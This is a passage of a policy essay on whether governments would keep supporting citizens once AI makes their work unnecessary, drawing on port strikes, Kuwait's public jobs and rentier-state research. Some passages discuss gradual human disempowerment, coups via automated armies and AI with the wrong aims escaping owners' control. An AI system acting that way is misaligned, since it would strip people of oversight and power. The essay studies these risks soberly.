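The nearest real case is a dispute involving 250 security guards who check identification at the gates and patrol the terminals at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Sisneros (2026), in *Ports of Long Beach, LA brace for strike*, reports that they make up 2 per cent of their union's workforce at the ports but work at terminals handling about 85 per cent of Long Beach's cargo and 33 per cent of Los Angeles's. They reached a tentative deal on 21 November 2026, the day their contract expired. According to MyNewsLA's *Security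 Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026), the employers' last reported offer would have raised full-time guards' average earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000.

Much of the guards' power came from other workers, because the employers expected thousands of dockers, clerks and foremen to honour the picket line. The terminals might have found other people to check passes, but they could not have replaced all the dockers. A compliance officer lacks that support unless essential staff at the bank would stop work for her.

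A signature alone gives an employee a real veto only if the company can neither get it from somebody else nor punish her for refusing. A structural engineer comes close to having such a veto, because any colleague who approves an unsafe building also risks losing a licence. A bank employee doesn't if her manager can pass the file to someone more willing to sign.

Even a real veto can be abolished overnight, because it exists only in law. If parliament removed the requirement for a loan signature, the bank could clear its backlog that evening, since the AI system would already have made the decisions. By contrast, the American president could have suspended the 2024 dock strike for 80 days, according to SupplyChainBrain's *ILA Workers Strike for First Time in 47 Years*, but somebody would still have had to unload the ships. A strike by people who only sign things would also give their employer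 a strong argument for abolishing the signature.

How soon a legislature would do that is uncertain. According to Refslund and Arnholtz, the Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi thought institutions largely reflect the current balance of power. If he was right, signature rules will disappear soon after workers lose their other leverage. Refslund and Arnholtz themselves think institutions can outlast the balance that produced them and become a source of power. The agreement that kept firemen on diesel locomotives lasted for decades, but a strong union backed it. The European Union's rules on human oversight of AI have no such backing, and the EU has already postponed them.

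### Why service economies have stayed democratic

Borretti argues that a small group of workers can be enough to prevent dictatorship, because the material part of an economy is equally vital whether it employs 95 per cent of people or 5 per cent. This is his reply to the objection that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming dictatorships. About 80 per cent of the French economy is services, he writes, but workers in the rest can still paralyse the country with a strike. Office workers benefit from that power but don't have it themselves.

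The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which move more than 31 per cent of America's containerised goods, support his claim that a few workers can stop a great deal. But those workers don't necessarily use their power for anyone else. Giving all 250 guards the full raise would cost at most about $7 million a year, far less than closing the ports would cost. As the vital group shrinks, an employer or a government can satisfy it more cheaply without conceding anything to the rest of the population.

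Dockers do sometimes strike for wider causes. On 30 October 2026, dockers at 113 ports in 22 countries struck against arms shipments and for better pay, according to MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments* (2026). Campaigners said the strike would hold up cargo worth $2.8 billion, but Reuters could not verify the figure. Disrupting trade for a day still falls far short of changing a government's foreign policy.

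Borretti admits he doesn't much like his own reply, because it is hard to falsify. It allows democracies to survive until machines take over the last vital work, so their survival so far is no evidence against it. A smaller claim would be easier to test, which is that dockers at a port that has automated should win less than dockers at similar ports that have not, if he is right about work. Even a clear result would not show what happens to a democracy.

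### Power that does not come from work

Pensioners are a more direct problem for the condition. They have no jobs and seldom take up arms, but Borretti himself calls the baby boomers the most powerful group in every Western country. He thinks this is because the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos, and he ranks this kind of inertia as the most likely reason his forecast would fail.

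Pensioners also vote, and many own homes and have savings. They have allies among workers, because most workers expect to retire. A 30-year-old who has never found steady work has a vote but probably little property. Her most likely allies are people who still have jobs but fear losing them.

Votes matter because people keep them even when their work isn't needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Borretti would answer that a vote counts only while those who control force respect the result. That objection is serious if armies are automated, but much weaker for the years to 2031, when governments will still rely on human soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders.

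Property could replace some of the leverage that people lose at work. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that people who own and control a piece of the AI economy could have real power instead of hoping for a basic income. Control is harder to get than ownership, because someone with a few shares in an AI company receives dividends but can't influence what it does. The shares are also worth only what the courts will enforce.

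Organisation is another source of power, although it works best when members have something to withhold. Refslund and Arnholtz point out that a large membership means little if members are not willing to act, and that workers with little structural power may have to rely on allies and the law. AI may also make organising harder through personalised wages and prices, as Levine (2026) argues in *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*. Two couriers paid differently for the same trip may not realise they have the same complaint.

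### Comparing pointless work with unemployment

People who are no longer needed for production could end up in pointless jobs, unemployed with a public income, or unemployed without one. None of them could win much by striking, but their positions differ in other ways.

| | Job that is pointless to the employer | Unemployed with a public income | Unemployed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | A wage, for as long as the employer chooses to pay it | A payment, probably lower than a wage | Savings, family or charity |
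| Dependence | On an employer who would lose no output by dismissing her | On a law that covers millions of people | On whoever is willing to help |
| Daily contact with colleagues | Yes, unless she works from home | None | None |
| Ability to organise | Easy to meet people, but risky to complain | Plenty of time and a shared interest, but no workplace | A strong grievance, but little money |
| Visibility of the loss | Low, because she counts as employed | High, unless she stops looking for work | High, with the same exception |

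For most people the pointless job would be the most comfortable of these. It also has one political advantage, because a workplace brings people together, and Refslund and Arnholtz describe local organisation as the foundation of union power at higher levels. But the employer can dismiss surplus workers one at a time, and each has a reason to keep quiet and hope that someone else is dismissed first.

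People living on a public income would be just as dependent as people in pointless jobs, but they would all depend on the same decision. Cutting that income would hurt millions of voters at once, just as cutting pensions would. That makes a public income a better basis for political organisation than a pointless job, provided that elections still matter. But it would not be enough by itself. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the Substack writer jesswhittles argues that a universal basic income would give people money to live on, which is very different from giving them power in a society where they have no jobs.

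She suggests that society might reserve certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure for people, to preserve humanity's collective power. A human operator at a power station might then be pointless to the employer but useful to society, because the operator could refuse a dangerous order. This would work only if the operator could actually stop the machines, rather than just watch a screen.

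### Whether pointless jobs delay a response

Keeping unneeded people employed would hide how much leverage they had lost. Suppose a company has 100 workers, and machines take over a tenth of their original work every year. If the company kept everyone, a strike would stop 80 per cent of output after two years but only 20 per cent after eight, though the payroll would still list 100 people. If it dismissed ten people a year instead, the others would see the danger in the first year, when they could still stop most of the work.

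Workers could also lose their bargaining power later and more suddenly. If all of a company's other work has to wait for the tasks that people still do, a strike would stop the whole company. Workers would lose that power once machines could do the last of those tasks, and they might feel secure until it was too late to bargain.

Amodei is more hopeful about keeping people on. He thinks that in a very rich economy, companies might be able to pay employees long after they stop providing economic value in the traditional sense. He also wants accurate data on job displacement as it happens. He describes continued pay and his other proposals as ways to buy time. That time is valuable because people with wages can pay union dues and plan ahead, while a government facing millions of sudden layoffs might adopt whatever policy it could pass quickly.

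But the time helps only if somebody uses it. The dockers and nurses negotiated limits on automation and AI while their employers still needed them. People in pointless jobs would have less to bargain with, and few would want to announce that their work was unnecessary. Politicians would see a low unemployment rate and feel little pressure to act. Pointless employment would probably delay a response unless someone measured the loss in another way. Whittles mentions AI's share of national output, which could reveal the loss even if nobody had been dismissed.

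So far, employers seem to be hiding little of the loss in this way, because they are hiring fewer young people instead. That is also hard to see, because layoff counts leave out graduates who were never hired. These graduates also can't strike, because they have no job.

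## Why a state would look after people it does not need

Someone without a job cannot strike and has to rely on savings, family or the government. A government can tax whoever still produces things and share the money with everyone else, as it already does with pensioners. Several writers on AI think governments would gradually lose the incentive to do this if they no longer needed most people's work.

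### The argument from need

Governments pay for schools, hospitals and courts partly because they benefit from them. Educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. They also staff the army and the civil service, and their work strengthens the country against its rivals. If AI could do all of this work, a government could tax the companies that own the machines, defend itself with drones and run its offices with software. It would then benefit less from spending on people, so it would spend less on them.

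The last step of the argument is the weakest. Governments also spend money on people who will never repay it, such as those with severe disabilities, and a weaker incentive may still be enough for a state to look after its people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if elections went ahead as usual. States depend on their citizens for taxes, security and administration. Each time an office replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, the state needs the cooperation of slightly fewer people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have less influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs.

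In *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten a leader's hold on power. Once AI brings in the money instead, governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in people, which Drago and Laine call the "intelligence curse". They accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but doubt that a government would keep paying for schools if educated people earned it nothing.

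David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, puts more weight on competition between countries. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. He thinks AI could put countries that give people a real say at a disadvantage. He also expects jobless citizens to become a nuisance to their governments. If a basic income is all they have, they can get ahead only by campaigning for a bigger one, so many would become full-time activists.

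These accounts differ most over who ends up in control. Drago and Laine expect a small group of people to control the machines and keep most of the gains, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even this group could lose control. Duvenaud expects people to lose influence slowly, then faster, for example through a coup, once machines make up much of the army. He thinks people might still live comfortably for a long time after losing much of their influence, because AI would make most goods and services cheaper. That comfort would be at risk if something basic, such as land or energy, became scarce and people had to compete with machines for it.

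### What a job is worth to the treasury

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 25 per cent. A productive worker earns 100 and adds 150 to her company's output, which leaves a profit of 50. The government collects 30 from her wage and 12.5 from the profit, so it loses 42.5 if she stops working.

A colleague also earns 100 but adds nothing. He pays 30 in wage tax, but his salary reduces the company's profit by 100 and therefore its profit tax by 25. If the company dismissed him, the government would lose only 5. If he had a pointless job in a ministry instead, the government would pay him 100 and get 30 back, a net cost of 70.

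The figures change if the government has to support people who lose their jobs. The last column of the table is based on an unemployment benefit of 40.

| Job | Effect on the budget if it ends, with no benefit | Effect if the government pays a benefit of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Productive private job | Loses 42.5 | Loses 82.5 |
| Pointless private job | Loses 5 | Loses 45 |
| Pointless public job | Saves 70 | Saves 30 |

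A government that pays generous benefits therefore has a good reason to want companies to keep people they don't need. But that reason comes almost entirely from its own promise to pay. If it abolished the benefits, it would lose almost nothing when companies dismissed those people.

Suppose a machine replaces the productive worker. The employer pays 60 for it, of which 40 is profit for the supplier. The employer's own profit rises to 90, so the two companies have 130 of taxable profit between them and pay 32.5. The government loses 10, or 20 if the supplier pays its tax abroad. It could recover the original 42.5 by raising the profit tax to about 33 per cent, or 47 per cent if it can tax only the employer. So a government could manage without the worker's taxes if it can tax the machine's owners.

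This change might not show up in official figures for years. If machines take over the work of a million such people but their employers keep them all on full pay, the payroll stays the same and the government still collects 30 million in wage tax. But the government would now lose only 5 million if all the workers left, compared with 42.5 million when their work was useful.

Drago and Laine suggest treating a change in where governments get their money as a warning sign, but this sign would work badly if companies kept people in pointless jobs. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to more than triple to match oil's share in Norway and grow 23-fold to match its share in Saudi Arabia.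 The sign would work well if companies dismissed people, because wage taxes would fall at the same time.

### What oil states do with their money

Oil states offer the best evidence about governments that don't depend on their people's work. A **rentier state** lives mainly on rent, income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield. According to *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014), Hossein Mahdavy published the first modern study of rentier states, mainly about Iran, in 1970. Little more appeared until 1987, when Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited an influential book on the subject. Luciani distinguished states that tax what their people produce from those that distribute income they already have.

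Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this difference. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains that Beblawi and Luciani's theory predicts generosity, because rulers use the money to keep people quiet. Mathematical models of rulers' behaviour predict neglect, because a ruler who has oil gains little from an educated population and may have more to fear from one.

Some states with their own income look after their people, and others neglect them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty while the president's circle keeps the oil money.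 *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty too. Oman's record makes that hard to believe, and it weakens the claim that a state with its own income will naturally abandon its people.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when an organised movement threatens to overthrow them, as a rebellion did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Short-lived protests are not enough, and rulers usually treat separatists as a military problem because better schools won't satisfy people who want their own country. Plots within the elite have little effect on welfare either, since a ruler can pay off the plotters directly. Oil matters because it lets a ruler afford both soldiers and schools, whereas a poorer government might have to choose between them.

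To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog compared oil states that faced such movements with those that did not. One of their methods, **generalised synthetic control**, uses data from unthreatened countries to estimate what would have happened in a threatened country without the threat. Over the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one, and access to health care and education was more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. The method can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, but countries without oil showed no similar effect, which supports their explanation.

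Norway shared its oil money without needing a rebellion. Drago and Laine put its national investment fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. They attribute this to Norway having a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. But Norway only partly tests their argument, because about 70 per cent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs its people to work.

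### Kuwait's government jobs

Kuwait is the closest precedent for an economy in which income from a resource pays for pointless jobs. About 80 per cent of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026). They work shorter hours than people in comparable private jobs, have more security and earn 40 to 60 per cent more. Their pay and allowances cost more than 31 per cent of national income and could reach 45 per cent by 2050 if hiring continued at its current pace. Unlike the government in the earlier example, Kuwait's government doesn't tax wages, so it recovers none of this money that way.

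Hertog (2020), in *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, calls these jobs "quasi-welfare", a way to give citizens a share of the oil income, though richer households benefit more. The jobs also help the government stay in power. The Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East, explained that ministers and most members of parliament wanted to keep the economy in public hands so they could control who received the benefits.

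It is unclear how many of the jobs are pointless. In The Times Kuwait's *Over half of public employees unproductive*, the economist Jassim Al-Saadoun says that most ministries have too many citizens who are "practically idle the whole day", though he excludes areas that lack Kuwaiti staff, such as education and nursing. Another Kuwaiti economist told Zawya that the government rarely dismisses citizens, however little they produce. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but the IMF finds that Kuwait's public services lag behind those of its neighbours despite the cost, which suggests that many of the extra staff add little.

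In March 2026, during a regional conflict, Kuwait's government limited attendance in its offices to 30 per cent of staff (Arab Times, *Kuwait Limits Government Workforce Presence to 30%, Shortens Workday to Six Hours*, 2026). This was a poor test of leaving posts empty and can't show that the other 70 per cent were unnecessary, because staff took turns in the office, some may have worked from home, and a ministry can postpone much of its work for a few weeks.

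Foreigners do most of the country's other work. They hold 96.4 per cent of private-sector jobs, according to GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026), and all of the 883,308 jobs in domestic service. Yet Kuwait treats its own idle officials better than these workers, so production alone does not decide whom a government looks after. In 2026 the education ministry decided that it had 33,268 surplus staff and began by ending the contracts of 7,019 foreign teachers, according to GDN Online's *Kuwait Education Ministry terminates contracts of 7,000 teachers*.

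So in Kuwait, citizenship matters more than usefulness in how the state treats people. The foreigners' position is an imperfect counterexample to the argument from need, because the country needs them as a group but can replace almost any one of them with another migrant. Still, the government pays its citizens well for work it often doesn't need, and it would have little reason to do that if the argument were right.

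### How hard it is to cut them

The number of Kuwaitis in government jobs grew from about 103,000 in 1992 to 397,600 at the end of 2023, according to Kuwait Times' *397,600 Kuwaitis work in the public sector, 84.6% of total workforce*. It then stopped growing, and was 397,165 in June 2026, according to GPA, which uses figures from the same official agency. By then, the share of working citizens in government jobs had fallen from 84.6 to 80.1 per cent.

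The government has done this mostly by hiring less. The IMF reports that in 2024, for the first time in a decade, Kuwaitis filled more new jobs in private companies than in the public sector. Many officials also retired. In January 2026 the Civil Service Council approved a change in the law to link allowances to performance. The IMF wants the government to hire no more people than retire. More radical changes face political pressure, according to The New Arab's *Kuwait mulls new taxes to lower its growing budget deficit*.

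Saudi Arabia has moved further towards private employment. The IMF's *Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that private employment rose by an average of 12 per cent in 2024 and that unemployment among Saudis fell to a record low of 7 per cent. It attributes slower public hiring to the transfer of staff to bodies outside the government, so part of the change may be existing jobs that were reclassified.

The 2026 conflict tested the willingness of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to keep paying public employees. The World Bank expected Kuwait's economy to shrink by 6.4 per cent that year, assuming three months of restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The IMF (2026) expected stable public employment to support domestic spending in Saudi Arabia. A government payroll is useful in a crisis because people with secure wages keep buying things, even if their work is pointless.

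Kuwait can also afford to wait. The IMF cites an estimate that its investment fund was worth 640 per cent of national income at the end of 2025, enough to pay the present public wage bill for about 20 years. China's state enterprises had no such savings when they shed their surplus workers. A government with a large income from AI would be closer to Kuwait's position, so it could keep pointless jobs going well beyond 2031.

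Hertog would rather replace the jobs with money. In The New Arab's *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, he proposes a payment to every adult citizen, funded by cutting energy subsidies and public employment. People who left government jobs would receive the payment in exchange. He considers this the hardest way to share wealth to tamper with, which may be why rulers prefer jobs. A minister can give a job to a supporter or deny a promotion to a critic, but has less control over a payment that everyone gets.

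### Does oil keep dictators in power?

A state can look after people well without giving them a say in how it is run. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Oil also increases some kinds of corruption and is associated with violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

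Most studies of this question compare countries since 1960 or 1970. These comparisons can mislead because countries with oil differ from others in many ways. Dictatorship could also be a cause of dependence on oil rather than a result of it, for instance if a dictator scares away every business except oil companies.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid these problems by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. If oil props up dictators, a country should become more authoritarian as it relies more on oil, or at least less democratic than it would otherwise have been. They found no such link, and many of their results suggested that resources were good for democracy.

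Andersen and Ross then reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that no country produced much oil before 1918 and that foreign companies kept most of the profits in developing countries until the 1970s. Governments there began to live on oil money only when they nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, or five times the rate under a stricter definition of an oil producer.

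They also found a flaw in how Haber and Menaldo had interpreted the histories of 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Most of these countries had become more democratic, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence that resources did no harm. But countries without oil had moved further towards democracy over the same period, so oil could still have slowed the others down.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger case, because the theory concerns governments that receive oil money, and for most of Haber and Menaldo's period few did. But part of the gap after 1980 may be due to the end of the Cold War, which brought democracy to many Eastern European countries that had little oil. Adjusting for worldwide trends wouldn't remove the effect of a change that mainly affected one region.

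The result matters for AI in two ways. First, the usual explanation for oil's effect is that rulers use the money to lower taxes and hand out favours, which leaves many people better off but with less influence. Oil states provide more consistent evidence for this, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, than for mass poverty. Second, the evidence is mainly about dictatorships that fail to become democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided this.

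### Differences between AI and oil

An oilfield has one owner and a government can send soldiers to guard it, but many companies can develop AI, and competition between them may drive down prices until little profit is left to seize. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that AI could harm human rights if a few people controlled it, and recommends making AI available to everyone.

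Competition would change who receives the gains, but it wouldn't make displaced workers valuable to the treasury again. In the earlier example, the supplier charged 60 for a machine that cost it 20. If rivals forced the price down to 20, the supplier's profit would disappear, but the employer would save 40 and taxable profit would still total 130. If employers then had to cut their own prices, customers would receive most of the gain and the government could tax sales instead. Drago and Laine expect the owners of land and energy to do well too, and more competition between AI companies would not stop that.

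AI income is also easier to move than oil income. An oil company can't take the oilfield with it if taxes rise, but an AI company might report its profits in another country or build its next data centre there. Drago and Laine worry that taxing AI to pay for a basic income would make a country fall behind its rivals. These pressures would make AI states less generous than oil states with the same income, unless governments agreed on a minimum tax.

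The comparison with oil may be too optimistic in one respect. Gulf governments know that oil will run out or lose its value, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens for other work. AI won't run out, as Drago and Laine note, so a government that relied on it might never need its people again.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that AI raises output and therefore tax revenue, which the government spends on things like transport, courts and education. These make companies more productive, so output rises again. The argument is sound as long as people do much of the work. Once they no longer do, machines would still need roads and courts, but better schools would do little for production. The reason to fund schools would then have to be that people value them. The paper does note that public services also benefit citizens directly, but that alone doesn't give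 a ruler who ignores citizens a reason to provide them.

### Laws and early warning

In a later essay in the series, Drago and Laine acknowledge that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives, but they think incentives win in the long run. One of their examples is ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could carry bronze weapons, and that elite held power. Iron later allowed rulers to arm much larger armies, and inequality fell. If this example is a good guide, technology can change who has power. But such changes took generations, so the example is little help in predicting what a country with elections and independent courts will do by the end of 2031.

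Duvenaud's worry about full-time activists could arise sooner, but democracies already handle something similar with pensioners. Politics would become more bitter if most people depended on the government for their income, and taxpayers might object more strongly if fewer people paid tax, but that doesn't mean elections would stop working.

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will have time to respond. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI does earn something, governments can tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. The post accepts that wealth and power could end up with a few owners and officials, but doubts that they would also lose control, assuming that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. It puts this loss of control at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power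 or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

That is reassuring for the owners, but everyone else would have to persuade them to share. A slow change helps only if people notice it in time, and pointless jobs would make it harder to notice. This is a good reason to act early. *Position* argues that governments should adopt a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI systems process, before they lose their incentive to look after people. The tax would raise money without anyone having to prove which jobs AI had replaced, although a later government could still spend it on something else.

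### Fear of unrest

A government may look after people because it fears them. Eibl and Hertog found this motive in oil states, and mass unemployment could strengthen it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it creates redundant and disaffected citizens and because these states can't frighten an AI system into obedience as they can a person.

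Drago and Laine reply that a dictator with AI could detect nearly every plot and use drones against an uprising. They also think a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last, because cutting them gives opponents something to unite around. Both views could be right, because the programmes lasted where people could still organise, and a government that could identify every organiser would have less to fear from cutting the programmes.

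An automated army could also change whom a ruler fears. Duvenaud points out that anyone who tries to seize power today has to persuade many soldiers to go along. If a few people control an army of machines, they become the main danger to the ruler. By Eibl and Hertog's reasoning, the ruler would then pay those few people rather than build hospitals. AI could therefore make a dictator less secure and still leave ordinary people with less.

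A government that pays for peace may have to pay a lot. Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that distributing oil wealth can prevent conflict if the share is large but trigger it if the share is small. They also found that direct payments to people were more effective at preventing conflict than payments to local governments. A very small basic income might therefore be a poor way to calm a country with mass unemployment.

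### What each forecast would do to governments' incentives

The forecasts give governments different reasons to act, and those reasons depend on whether voters can remove them.

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless private jobs | Little tax revenue at stake, but the jobs save money on benefits and keep voters calm | Companies bear most of the cost of keeping people occupied, and the ruler can put pressure on them |
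| Pointless public jobs | Expensive, but public employees vote and will defend their jobs | Expensive, but the ruler can reward supporters and punish critics |
| Mass unemployment | Millions of voters want an income, while the owners of AI may resist the tax | The ruler pays if people can organise a serious threat, and otherwise has little reason to |

In a democracy, pointless private jobs are the easiest outcome for a government to accept, because they cost it little and avoid an argument over who should pay for benefits. Mass unemployment would be much more painful, but a party could win an election by offering a solution.

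Autocrats have more reason than democratic governments to prefer jobs to cash, because jobs let them control individuals. Lawrence's forecast of performative work therefore seems more plausible in a rich autocracy than in a democracy, at least when the state is the employer. But a dictator who feared neither a rebellion nor a labour shortage could follow Equatorial Guinea's example instead of Kuwait's, and people there could not vote against him.

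These incentives will probably not change completely by the end of 2031. Even with the fastest adoption considered earlier, people would still do 60 per cent of the work, and most governments would depend on wage taxes and on human soldiers and officials. Workers in the occupations that AI replaced first could lose their value to the treasury much sooner, but they would have allies among people whose work the government needed. The next few years are therefore a better time to put a public income into law than any later period. If Eibl and Hertog are right about how welfare programmes last, people who already receive the payments will defend them.
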